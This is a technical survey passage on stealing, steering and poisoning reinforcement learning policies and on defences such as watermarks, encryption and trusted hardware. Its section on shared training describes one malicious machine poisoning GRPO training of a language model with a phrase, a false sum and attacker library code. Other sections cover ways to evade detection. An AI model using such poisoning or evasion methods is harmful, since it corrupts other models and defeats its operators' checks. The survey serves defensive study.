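A watermark may help an owner prove that a suspect policy is theirs, though it doesn't prevent theft. One early method trains the agent to take secret actions in a sequence of states that never occur in normal use. Chen and colleagues copied CartPole agents marked this way. The copies scored as well as the originals in the normal game but failed the watermark test, because the attacker had no examples from those states to copy.

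More recent watermarks are present in a policy's everyday behaviour. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) hides one in the small random variations that PPO policies add to a robot's movements. The owner generates these variations from a secret key and concentrates them in a chosen frequency band. This changes their pattern over time but not the probability of any single action.

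To check a suspect robot, the owner compares its recorded movements with the key's pattern. Under ideal conditions, the squared strength of the match is S/(S + 1), where S is the watermark's power divided by the power of everything else in the same frequency band. The method doesn't work on a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Amir and colleagues detected the watermark on a real wheeled robot from 50 seconds of motion capture, and almost perfectly from video in simulation. They discussed copying the policy as a way to remove the watermark but did not test it.

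Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, did run that test on a watermark of their own. Their victims were large robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements in simulation. Such models learn largely from demonstrations, so they are not typical reinforcement learning agents. Each movement starts from a list of random numbers z, which the owner mixes with a list r generated from a secret key:

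z′ = √(1 − β²) z + β r

The squares of the two factors add up to 1, so z′ has the same distribution as ordinary random numbers. With 16 test runs, the owner could identify every marked policy while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones.

Behavioural cloning erased the mark. Detection scored 0.504 and 0.508 on the copies of two models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. A copy learns what the original does repeatedly in a given situation, so it doesn't learn a mark that looks random. The mark of Amir and colleagues would probably disappear for the same reason.

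Liu and colleagues also tried a more repetitive mark, in which the robot's state selects one of a few fixed nudges. This mark survived copying better, with scores of 0.74 to 0.87, but it is easier to notice and allows fewer separate keys. *Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)* (2026) describes a mark that copies reportedly inherit inevitably. It steers choices between almost equally good options, and a copy can learn these choices because they recur. However, the method is for systems that route tasks among several agents, not for robot control.

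Owners can also identify a policy by its distinctive behaviour, without adding a mark. *FLARE* (2023) describes a way to fingerprint deep reinforcement learning agents by how they react to specially designed disturbances. In its threat model, the thief obtains the policy through a hardware or software flaw and may then modify it, so the method is aimed at stolen weights more than at policies copied from behaviour.

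### Making a policy harder to imitate

Zhuang and colleagues propose having a policy answer unrealistic queries with random actions. In their tests, this cut the copies' returns to between 0% and 7% of the original's, even after 50 million queries. An attacker might detect this defence by sending the same query twice and getting different answers from a normally deterministic policy. The owner could prevent that by always giving the same random answer to the same query. Neither version affects an attacker who already knows which inputs are realistic.

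A query limit would also slow this attack, but the attacker could spread the queries over several accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) discusses this threat for other kinds of model. Query limits do not help against an attacker who only watches the policy operate.

Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, tried to make the observations themselves useless. The owner trains several policies and picks one at random for each run. Imagine that one policy always passes a pillar on the left and another always passes it on the right. Someone who clones the mixed records learns to choose left or right at random at every step, and may dither in front of the pillar. Training maximises

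E[return of the ensemble] − β E[return of the clone]

where β sets how much performance the owner will give up to spoil the clone. Zhan and colleagues tested two tabular policies on a simulated 10×10 grid, where each step costs one point. The ensemble needed about 16 steps to reach the goal and its clone about 44, even though the clone had learned from a million steps.

With this protection, the agent takes many more steps than the best possible policy, which needs only 9. The protection also fails against an observer with memory, who can work out from the first few moves which policy is running. In preliminary tests with such an observer, the ensemble and its clone performed almost equally well.

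Behzadan and Hsu suggest a simpler defence, in which the agent chooses randomly among actions that are nearly as good as the best one. They did not test it, and the comparison in their printed algorithm is reversed, so it would include actions that are much worse than the best one and leave out those that are nearly as good.

### Is this cheaper than reading the hardware?

The table compares the routes by what each required in experiments. The route in the last row needs no experiment because it only involves reading an ordinary memory chip.

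| Route | Access | Data collected | What the thief gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the policy | Observations and actions, plus a simulator | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | A rough copy of a small policy |
| Querying the policy | An interface that accepts any input | 5 to 50 million queries | A copy with 21% to 101% of the return |
| Recording radiation | A probe close to the chip | Up to 20 million recordings | Some weights from the first layers |
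| Reading unencrypted memory | The device itself | One copy of the chip's contents | Every weight, exactly |

For a thief who only wants a policy that works, imitation is usually easier than measuring radiation because it needs no laboratory and produces a complete policy instead of a few layers. But reading unencrypted memory, where possible, is quicker than either and also captures how the policy behaves in rare situations that an observer might never see.

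A thief with a good simulator and a known reward could often train a competing traffic controller with fewer resources than it would take to copy one. Chen and colleagues estimate that their imitation step takes about as many resources as training a new agent, on top of the 250 agents needed to build the classifier. Copying makes more sense when the owner has spent heavily on tuning and real-world tests, or when the thief wants to find the weaknesses of one particular policy.

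## What can an attacker do by altering observations, actions or rewards in transit?

In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker secretly reads or changes messages sent over a network between an agent and its environment. The attacker can use recorded messages to copy the agent's policy, or change messages to influence what the agent does or learns without touching the chip.

Without an attacker, both ends of the link have the same record of each step. With one, the records can differ:

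1. The environment is in state s, but the agent receives s̃.
2. The agent chooses action a based on s̃, but the environment receives ã.
3. The environment produces a reward r and a new state s′, which depend on s and ã.
4. The agent receives r̃ and s̃′ instead.

The agent treats r̃ and s̃′ as the result of taking action a in state s̃, though the environment may never have been in that state or carried out that action. The attacker can also hold messages back, which has the effects of delay described earlier.

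| What the attacker alters | If the policy is fixed | If the agent is still learning |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent acts on a false situation | It also learns about the wrong states |
| Action | The environment does something the agent did not choose | The agent credits the result to the wrong action |
| Reward | No effect on actions, but monitoring may fail | The agent learns to prefer what the attacker rewards |

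### Steering a fixed policy

Wu and colleagues found fewer attacks on rewards or actions than on observations, where the usual method is a small distortion of the input.

Such distortions can make an agent pursue an attacker's goal as well as make it fail. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, attacked a deep Q-network that had learned to win at Pong. They wanted to make it hit the ball at the middle fifth of the opponent's line. They placed a second network in front of the first to add a small disturbance to each image. Then they trained the pair as a single agent, with the attacker's goal as the reward, but updated only the second network's weights. As training went on, the victim's play increasingly served the attacker's goal.

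This was a simulation, and the attacker needed full access to the victim's network during training. If the operator updated the policy, the attacker would have to train again. Wu and colleagues describe later attacks with fewer requirements. One steered simulated robot arms and vehicles without access to the victim's policy. In another, applying the same disturbance to every frame did more damage than making a new one for each frame. A constant disturbance would suit an attacker on a network link, who has little time for calculation before passing each message on.

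At a junction, the observation is a short list of queue lengths, so the attacker doesn't need to hide changes among thousands of pixels. The controller that Slooff and colleagues built accepts 256 states. An attacker who can report any of these states can trigger any phase that the policy would choose in at least one of them. To keep the wrong light green, they might report that the other road is empty. The main constraint is that the reports must be plausible, because a long queue that vanishes within five seconds could alert the operator.

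Replacing the action is even simpler, because the attacker needs to know only the message format. An intact policy would still receive observations of the growing queue and output the right phase, but that output would never reach the signal equipment. The equipment's safety rules would still apply. An operator could detect the attack by comparing the phases the agent sent with those the equipment received.

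A fixed policy does not use rewards, but the people or programs that supervise it may still rely on them. In the federated system of Wan and colleagues, the server restores saved weights after a lasting fall in reward. An attacker could lower the reported rewards to trigger needless repairs or raise them to hide real damage.

### Teaching an agent the wrong lesson

Suppose an agent has two actions. A always earns 1 and B always earns 0. The agent has already learned this, so its Q-values are 1 and 0. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no future reward, each update is

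Q ← 0.5 Q + 0.5 r̃

The attacker reports 0 whenever A earns 1, and 0.5 whenever B earns 0.

| Action taken | True reward | Reported reward | Q-value of A | Q-value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| B, as a random trial | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

After four false rewards, the agent prefers B. All four lie between 0 and 1, so a check for impossible values would miss them, though it could catch some of the rewards that a glitch corrupts inside the chip.

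If the attacker stops tampering now, the agent soon recovers. Two unaltered results for B lower its value to 0.0625, and the agent returns to A. But if the operator stops the learning while the agent prefers B, that mistaken preference becomes permanent.

The attacker could produce the same preference by swapping the actions and leaving the rewards alone. When the agent chooses A, the environment carries out B, and vice versa. The agent sees genuine rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B, so it learns to choose B. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) identifies two drawbacks for the attacker. The agent still collects as much reward as before, because the environment carries out A whenever the agent chooses B, and the attacker has to keep swapping for as long as the agent keeps choosing B.

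False observations can also corrupt learning, even if every reward arrives unaltered. In the earlier junction example, an update raised a Q-value from 10 to about 10.19. Suppose the attacker makes the new state look like a traffic jam, whose best value is −20 instead of 8. The update then gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (4 − 0.99 × 20), or 7.42, so a good decision looks like a bad one.

### How many messages must the attacker change?

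In the two-action example, the attacker has to report 0.5 every time the agent chooses B, which it now chooses most often, so the number of altered messages grows in proportion to the learning time. An attack would need fewer altered messages if it interfered only when the agent chose the other action, which happens less and less often as the agent learns.

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) worked out what such an attacker can achieve in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. The agent learns over T episodes, each with a fixed number of steps. The attacker wants a target policy to look strictly better than every other policy, and interferes only when the agent departs from it. Both the true rewards and the attacker's altered ones must lie between 0 and 1.

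They proved that changing only rewards, or only actions, is not always enough. A small counterexample with two states proves both claims:

| State | Reward for staying | Reward for moving to the other state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

Each episode has two steps, and the attacker wants the agent always to stay. From state 1, staying twice earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Moving first and then staying in state 2 earns 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. The attacker can report the reward for moving as 0 instead of 1, but must leave the 0.6 unchanged because staying is the target action. Moving first therefore still earns at least 0.6, more than the 0.5 from staying twice.

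An attacker who changes only actions can make the agent stay when it chooses to move. The agent then earns 0.5 whether it chooses to move or stay in the first step, so staying never looks strictly better than moving.

The attacker can succeed by combining the two methods, changing the move to a stay and reporting its reward as 0. The episode then earns 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, so staying twice looks best. Rangi and colleagues proved that this works for any target policy if every action has a positive average reward. The attacker doesn't need to know how the environment works.

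The proof of the cost rests on regret, which is the total reward an agent loses while learning, compared with always following the best policy. Good learning algorithms for small problems have a regret that grows roughly with √T. Under the combined attack, the target policy looks best, and each departure from it seems to cost the agent at least μ, the smallest average reward of any target action. An agent with low regret can't afford many departures, so

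number of altered steps ≤ regret / μ, which grows roughly with √T

If learning lasts 100 times as long, the attacker must alter only about ten times as many steps. For example, if 10,000 episodes required 100 altered steps, a million episodes would require about 1,000, a tenth as many per episode.

To succeed against every good learning algorithm, an attacker needs total interference that grows at least as fast as √T. Rangi and colleagues cite an algorithm whose regret grows with √T + C², where C is the total amount of interference. If C grows more slowly than √T, the regret grows more slowly than T, so the agent still follows good policies most of the time.

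If rewards have no limits, an attacker can succeed by falsifying rewards alone. Whenever the agent departs from the behavior the attacker wants, the attacker reports a penalty so large that no later reward could make up for it. The total amount of tampering again grows roughly with √T. An agent that rejects rewards outside the normal range would block this attack and force the attacker to change actions as well.

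Liu and Lai proved that changing only actions can still succeed if the target action is never the worst one available. Suppose three actions earn 1, 0.6 and 0.2, and the attacker wants the agent to choose the second. Whenever the agent chooses another action, the attacker substitutes the third. The first action then seems to earn 0.2, so the second looks best. This result is consistent with the counterexample of Rangi and colleagues, in which the target action in state 1 is the worst one.

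This attack requires knowing which action is worst. Liu and Lai also designed a version that estimates the worst action from the messages alone. Against one form of Q-learning, the number of altered actions grows only with the logarithm of the learning time.

All of these results are theorems about agents with a finite number of states and actions, and they assume that the attacker sees every message and can change it in time. The bounds on the attacker's effort apply only to agents with a guarantee of low regret, which deep Q-networks and PPO generally lack. The theorems therefore don't show whether a deep agent would take more or less effort to mislead.

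### How forged observations can give an attacker away

An attacker who redirects a system's actions may also need to hide the results. They can do this by replaying old observations. At a junction, for example, they could replay observations from a quiet night during rush hour. A more capable attacker eavesdrops until they can imitate the system, then sends the agent made-up observations while controlling the real system.

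In *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Rani and Franceschetti (2026) present Bellman Deviation Detection, a method for detecting this second attack. It needs only the Q-values the agent has already learned, not a model of the environment.

After each step, the agent calculates how far its Q-value is from the new estimate that Q-learning would use:

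d = Q(s,a) − r − γ V(s′)

V(s′) is the highest Q-value in the next state. Individual values of d vary by chance, so the agent averages them separately for each combination of state and action. If every Q-value is within ε of the correct one, each average in an undisturbed system settles within (1 + γ)ε of zero. The agent raises an alarm if any average falls outside that range, ignoring combinations it has seen too rarely.

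An attacker's imitation usually differs slightly from the real system. Suppose an action leads to a good state 80% of the time and a bad one otherwise. The reward plus discounted future value is 10 for the good state and 0 for the bad one, so the correct Q-value is 8. If the attacker has seen this action ten times and it led to the good state in seven, their forged observations will show the good state 70% of the time, and the results will average 7.

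If the agent's Q-value is exactly 8, the average deviation is 1. With γ = 0.5 and an error limit ε of 0.2, the alarm threshold is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, so the agent detects the attack. With an ε of 0.8, the threshold would be 1.2 and the agent would miss the attack.

Rani and Franceschetti proved that the method catches the attacker without false alarms, given enough observations, if

Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε

Φ is the smallest deviation that the attacker's errors cause across all state-action pairs. The factor of 2 accounts for the agent's own errors, which could partly cancel the deviation.

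The attacker's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the time spent listening, so listening four times as long halves the error. The agent must then halve the error in its own Q-values, which also takes about four times as much experience. The time the agent needs therefore grows in proportion to the attacker's listening time, and Rani and Franceschetti proved that no detection method can make it grow more slowly.

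The agent may still need far more time than the attacker. The required time grows in proportion to (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, which is about 9 for γ = 0.4, the value in their experiment, and about 4 million for γ = 0.99, the value in the junction controller of Slooff and colleagues. Detection is therefore likely to be much harder for agents that plan far ahead, although these figures are not waiting times, since other constants also affect the time required.

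Rani and Franceschetti ran a small simulation in which an agent with a table of Q-values moved along a line of 11 positions and sometimes overshot or fell short. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of learning times. The boundary between likely and unlikely detection was a straight line, as the theorem predicts. They leave deep agents to future work.

Detection can fail in several ways:

- **The attacker knows the system too well.** Someone who has listened for months may imitate it more accurately than a newly trained agent can judge. If each action always has the same result, the attacker needs to see it only once.
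- **The errors don't affect value.** If the attacker confuses two states that are equally good for the agent, the average doesn't change.
- **The attack is intermittent.** If the attacker forges 10% of the observations in the example above, the average deviation falls from 1 to 0.1, below the threshold of 0.3.
- **The damage comes first.** The guarantee applies only after the agent has seen each combination many times, and the attacker may need just a few minutes.

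An attacker who has stolen the Q-values might also avoid detection deliberately. If they can choose the reward as well as the next state, they can report r = Q(s,a) − γV(s′), which makes every deviation zero. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the reward follows from the forged states in the usual way.

### Listening without changing anything

An eavesdropper who alters nothing can still learn about the people an agent serves. An agent that adapts to someone's habits chooses different actions when that person is asleep, busy or out, so its actions can reveal which of these is true.

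*adaPARL* (Taherisadr, Stavroulakis and Elmalaki, 2023) tested an eavesdropping attack in a simulated home. A tabular Q-learning agent set the heating and cooling to suit a person who was sleeping, relaxing, doing housework or out. The eavesdropper saw only the temperature settings and sorted them into groups with a standard clustering method. For one simulated person, the groups matched the real activities 86% of the time. The method doesn't label the groups, but someone who knows how a thermostat works could guess which one means the home is empty.

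Identifying one of four equally likely activities takes 2 bits of information, and the agent's actions revealed about 1.45 bits on average across three simulated people. The leak grew as the agent learned, because an untrained agent acts mostly at random.

This eavesdropper was inside the cloud service, which had to decrypt the settings to use them, so encrypting the link would not have stopped the attack. Taherisadr and colleagues instead lowered the agent's reward whenever its actions revealed too much. This cut the eavesdropper's accuracy from 86% to 50%. Sending a random setting half the time cut it only to 65% and made the home less comfortable.

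In a second test, 15 people watched lectures on a screen or in virtual reality while a headset recorded their brain activity. An agent decided when to offer a break or change the format. With the same protection, an eavesdropper who saw only these decisions identified the person's mental state 44% of the time, and quiz performance fell by 15%. The researchers did not intercept a real network link.

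### Poisoning updates in shared training

An attacker can also alter the training material that agents exchange when they learn together over a network. In federated learning, the attacker could run one of the agents or replace the updates that an agent sends to the server. Message authentication would help against replaced updates, but not against an attacker who runs an agent and sends bad updates under a valid identity.

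*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several such attacks. In the crudest ones, an agent acts at random to spoil its own training data, or sends random numbers with a variance of 1,000 instead of an update. Numbers that large could ruin a plain average of the agents' updates, but a server can limit the damage by taking the median of each parameter.

More careful attacks take the server's method into account. Suppose five honest agents propose changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 to a weight, so the median is 0.3. If two dishonest agents both send 0, the median falls to 0.2. A change of 0 doesn't look extreme, but the attacker can repeat this for every weight in every round.

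A dishonest agent can also corrupt the data it learns from. *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes attacks in which malicious agents alter their own rewards, train on them and send the resulting parameters to the server, which never sees the rewards. The proposed defence gives each agent's policy credit according to its performance, so it depends on performance measurements that malicious agents can't fake.

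### Poisoning shared experience

Other systems exchange recorded experience instead of parameters, which is common when developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models. The model is the agent, its action is a written answer, and a program scores the answer. Sending text takes far less bandwidth than sending billions of weights.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, showed how one dishonest machine can exploit this. They studied Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares several answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is

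(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation

Suppose one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73. Training then makes every word of that answer more likely, including any unwanted phrase the attacker has added to it.

In the main experiments, four copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained together, and one of them was malicious. Blagoev and colleagues measured how often the three honest models picked up the unwanted behaviour:

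| What the attacker added to correct answers | Effect on the honest models |
|---|---|
| A meaningless phrase | In almost 100% of answers after about 40 rounds |
| The false sum 2 + 2 = 5 | In about 90% of answers |
| Code that loads the attacker's software library | In over 50% of answers |
| Needless length | Answers more than twice as long |

The training ran on a cluster of real machines, but nobody attacked a live network. Hiding the correct answers from the participants did not help, because the attacker could generate many solutions and take the most common result. Having every machine contribute answers to each question did help when only a very small share of the answers was malicious. When each machine chose its own questions, the attacker controlled every answer to some of them, and even a small share of malicious answers was enough for the attack to work.

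Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, each machine checked whether its own copy of the model could plausibly have produced every word. This blocked the phrase and the malicious code, but not the false sum, since "5" is a fairly likely continuation. In the second, a larger language model judged each answer. It blocked the phrase and the code completely, and the honest models eventually unlearned the false sum, but in a separate test it rejected about a quarter of good, honest answers. Neither defence stopped the overlong answers, which were correct and came from the model itself. The attackers did not try to get around the defences.

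### Checking work from untrusted machines

Prime Intellect, a company that develops distributed training, used such checks when training its INTELLECT-2 language model. Untrusted machines generated answers with the latest version of the policy and calculated the rewards, and other machines, called validators, checked the work. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) lists three kinds of check, which cover the computation, how the machine sampled its answers and whether the data make sense.

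The computation check uses *TOPLOC* (2025), which makes a compact fingerprint of the numbers inside the network as the network writes an answer. A validator repeats the calculation and compares the fingerprints. Validation can be up to 100 times faster than writing the answer, because the validator has the whole text and can process all the words at once. The comparison tolerates small rounding differences between graphics processors. In tests, it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the number format, without false alarms.

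Validators can save more time by checking a random sample. If they check 10% of the batches, a machine that submits 20 false ones has a 12% chance of escaping detection. Prime Intellect's system also rewards valid work and penalises invalid work, so cheating is unprofitable if the penalty is large enough. But someone who wants to sabotage the model may accept the penalty, and could do some damage before a validator catches them.

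A fingerprint shows that a particular model processed a particular text, but not that the text is harmless. The overlong answers in Blagoev and colleagues' experiments would probably pass this check, because the attacker generated 80 genuine answers per question and submitted the longest of those with the highest reward. To prevent that, the system must also control the random numbers each machine uses. If all the machines have the same model, use assigned random numbers and calculate identically, any of them can regenerate another's answer and reject the original if the two differ. Blagoev and colleagues suggested this but did not test it.

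These checks might also catch a machine whose weights were altered by a bit flip, since it would no longer be running the agreed model. They could still miss a flip whose effect on the calculation is small enough to fall within the tolerance for rounding differences.

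## Do encryption, protected hardware and integrity checks stop these attacks?

Wu and colleagues propose trusted execution environments, cryptographic hardware and more robust sensing as remedies for hardware-level threats. The studies they cite for these remedies are about blockchain data sources, vehicle cybersecurity and radio sensing, so their survey contains no evidence that any of the remedies protects a policy.

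Tests on other systems suggest that each defense stops some attacks. Encryption stops an attacker from altering messages on the network, but not from fooling the sensor. Protected processors keep out other tenants and the cloud provider's software, but their manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the protection they claim, and those attacks are a bigger worry for edge devices.

### One message from a radar

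Suppose a roadside radar sends message number 417 to a junction controller, reporting that 12 vehicles are waiting on the north road. The radar and the controller share a secret key. Authenticated encryption uses the key to scramble the contents and to calculate a tag, a short number that depends on the whole message. The controller recalculates the tag and rejects the message if the result differs from the tag it received.

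An attacker who changes the 12 to 0 needs a new tag and, without the key, can only guess one. A guess at a 16-byte tag succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. The attacker could instead record message 417 and resend it during the next rush hour. Its tag is still valid, but the controller ignores the copy because it has already accepted number 417.

The same message can still mislead the controller or fail to arrive:

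- **False reading.** If someone makes the radar see an empty road, the radar attaches a valid tag to the wrong count.
- **Compromised endpoint.** An attacker who takes over the radar can send any count with a valid tag.
- **Blocked message.** If someone cuts the cable, the controller can tell that message 417 is missing but not what it contained.

A counter also can't reveal a delay if every message arrives late but in order. The radar must therefore timestamp each message, and the controller must reject old ones. Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro (2025), in *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs*, built such a system for military drones that run a conventional autopilot. It adds a timestamp and a 16-byte tag to each command, and discards duplicates and anything outside a 400-millisecond window. A drone that acts 50 times a second makes 20 decisions in that time, so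 an attacker could still delay commands enough to affect its behaviour.

Rebolo and colleagues assume that an enemy can capture a drone or control station and extract its keys. They therefore give each station a signed list of the commands it may send, which the commander can revoke. This limits what the enemy can do with a stolen key, at least after the revocation arrives.

Robots that use ROS 2, a widely used robotics framework, can encrypt and authenticate their messages too. *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (2019) explores ways to bypass this protection through the robot's own credentials and cryptography library.

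A learning agent needs the same protection for its rewards. If each reward is also labeled with the number of the decision it scores, the agent can match a late reward to the right action, but it still learns nothing from a reward that never arrives.

### Is there enough time to encrypt?

A control loop that runs 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each decision. Small policies use very little of that. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) reports on-device times of 0.01 to 0.08 milliseconds per decision for tiny networks that balance a pole on a cart.

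Encryption takes longer than running such a policy, but it still fits within a 20-millisecond control loop. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (Gambo, Islam and colleagues, 2026) measured delays in DDS, the messaging system that ROS 2 also uses, between two desktop computers on Wi-Fi. Encryption and authentication raised the average delay from 1.9 to 2.1 milliseconds for 32-byte messages, and from 3.5 to 4.0 milliseconds for 8,192-byte messages. A loop that handles two messages, one observation and one action, would therefore lose 0.4 to 1 millisecond, or 2% to 5% of its time. An embedded board would probably lose more.

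In *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), encrypting messages in the robot software ROS 2 and also sending them through a virtual private network raised the mean delay to about 4.19 times that of unprotected messages. The effect on a control loop depends on the original delay. At that ratio, protection would add about 0.3 milliseconds to a message that takes 0.1, and about 16 to one that takes 5. The ratio is probably lower on a slow connection than on a fast local one, because the cryptography takes about the same time on both. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) makes this point about drone messages, which took less than 0.03 milliseconds in its single-computer test but typically take 2 to 5 in the air.

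Setting up a secure connection is much slower. Rebolo and colleagues cite a scheme in which a drone and its ground station took about 213 milliseconds to authenticate each other. A system making 50 decisions per second would make more than ten in that time. A drone can authenticate before take-off, but switching to another ground station in flight would interrupt its commands unless the old connection stayed open.

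A delay can also do harm even when the agent still meets its deadlines. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a real robot that acts ten times a second and normally takes about 40 milliseconds from camera image to action. When the researchers raised the inference time from 5 to 60 milliseconds, the robot's movements became jittery and its performance fell substantially. The total delay was then about 95 milliseconds, still within the 100 milliseconds between decisions. Operators should therefore measure how an added delay affects the task, as well as whether the agent still meets its deadlines.

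### Keeping keys on a separate chip

Cryptographic hardware stores secret keys in a separate chip or an isolated part of the processor. The main program can use it to decrypt a file or sign a message but cannot read the keys. An attacker who copies the device's memory chip then gets only an encrypted policy, which blocks the quickest way to obtain the weights. The device can also check the policy file's signature at startup and refuse to load an altered file.

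Many devices decrypt the policy's weights into ordinary memory before running it, and an attacker can read or change them there. An attacker who controls the main program can also make the security chip sign false messages without learning its signing key. A glitch may also disrupt the signature check itself, much as attackers used a voltage glitch to break into the start-up code of Nvidia's Tegra X2.

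### Checking whether a reading makes sense

More robust sensing addresses false readings, which encryption does not stop. One method compares independent sensors. If a radar detects no vehicles and a loop in the road counts 12, the controller can detect the conflict but cannot determine which sensor is wrong. A camera count of 11 would indicate that the radar is wrong, unless the attacker has falsified the readings of two of the three sensors.

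Another method checks sensor readings against the limits of the physical system. Suppose at most three vehicles can leave a lane in five seconds of green. A queue of 12 cannot drop to zero between two decisions five seconds apart, and it cannot shrink at all while the light is red. An attacker who knows the rule could still report 9, 6, 3 and 0 over the next 20 seconds of green while the real queue shrinks more slowly.

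A third method looks for unusual behaviour by the agent. Wu and colleagues describe AD3, which learns how an agent's actions normally follow one another and raises an alarm when the pattern changes. They tested it on deep agents playing three Atari games. It is less sensitive to attacks that aim for one particular action or that interfere rarely, as a careful attacker at a junction probably would. It can also raise many false alarms in short tasks.

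Li and colleagues did not test their repair model against an attacker. An attacker can make several false readings consistent with one another, which seldom happens with random faults.

### How a protected processor proves what it runs

A trusted execution environment keeps the policy isolated even after it is decrypted. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that this isolation separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and the customer who controls the data.

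Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a recent server of this kind. An Intel processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the cloud provider's software never holds, and encrypted connections extend the protection to Nvidia B200 graphics processors. Before sending a policy to such a machine, its owner can ask for proof of what the machine is running, a process called attestation:

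1. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it loaded at launch.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The graphics processor supplies a signed report of its own.
3. The owner checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with the expected one.
4. If everything matches, the owner sends the key that unlocks the policy.

How much protection encryption gives depends on the chip. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 encrypts data coming from the main processor but not data in the graphics processor's own memory or on direct links between several H100s. The next generation encrypts data in both places.

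Attestation shows which program is running, not whether it is safe. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's protected hardware, notes that the hardware protects the environment but not the program inside it. If a supplier has hidden a backdoor in the policy, the machine will still attest to that policy. The cloud provider can still pause or slow the program, because it decides when the program runs.

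Protection against bit flips is less certain than protection against spying. Asad and Grunseid write that the hardware detects corrupted memory, but they measured only speed and assumed the security guarantees held. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEE.fail* that Intel's server chips lack integrity protections that its earlier chips for personal computers had. Intel says an optional mode on recent server processors restores some of them. Without integrity checks, flipping one encrypted bit would typically scramble a whole 16-byte block, or four 32-bit weights, when the processor decrypts it. An attacker could no longer choose the exact new value that precise bit-flip attacks require, but could still ruin the policy.

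### What the protection costs

The published measurements all come from language models. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Mozilla found in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* that protection increased the average response time by 21% for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 27% for one with 30 billion. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, found that a well-configured B200 server lost 1% to 3% of its output, while standard software lost 30% to 40%. The two teams used different chips, software and measures, so the difference between their results does not show how much the hardware has improved.

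For a policy, the delay added to each task is more useful than these percentages. Every task that the main processor sent to the graphics processor took about 12 microseconds longer, so a small policy that needs ten such tasks would lose 0.12 milliseconds per decision. In a synthetic test with about 181 tasks per step, protection raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. The extra 3.8 milliseconds would take up nearly a fifth of a 20-millisecond interval. Bundling the tasks into one reduced the extra time to 0.09 milliseconds.

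These figures leave out start-up and attestation. An operator whose controller must recover quickly after a crash would have to measure those separately.

### Reading the memory from outside

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that place an interposer, a small circuit board, between a server's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains the weakness behind two of them, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Until the key changes, the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address into the same scrambled pattern.

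If a junction controller writes its chosen phase to one address and nothing else in that block of memory changes, an attacker would see a different pattern for each phase. The attacker could then match each pattern to its phase by watching the traffic lights.

Weights are harder to read this way, because an attacker has nothing to compare their patterns with. It is easier to get them with a stolen attestation key, which lets the attacker make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one and wait for the owner to send it the policy.

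SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes how WireTap stole such a key from SGX, an older Intel technology. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that their attack mainly breaks confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity. For a policy, breaking confidentiality roughly means stealing its weights, and breaking integrity means changing them. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the attack affects both Intel and AMD servers.

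TEE.fail extended the method to servers with newer DDR5 memory. Chuang and colleagues stole an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine and extracted signing keys from a protected AMD machine. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running programs with no protection, by presenting a report from a graphics processor in another computer. They did not have to break the graphics processor's own encryption.

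Some attacks do not require physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

| Attack | Access | Equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Server's motherboard | Under €50 | Reads and writes protected memory |
| WireTap | Server's memory slots | Under $1,000 | Steals an Intel attestation key |
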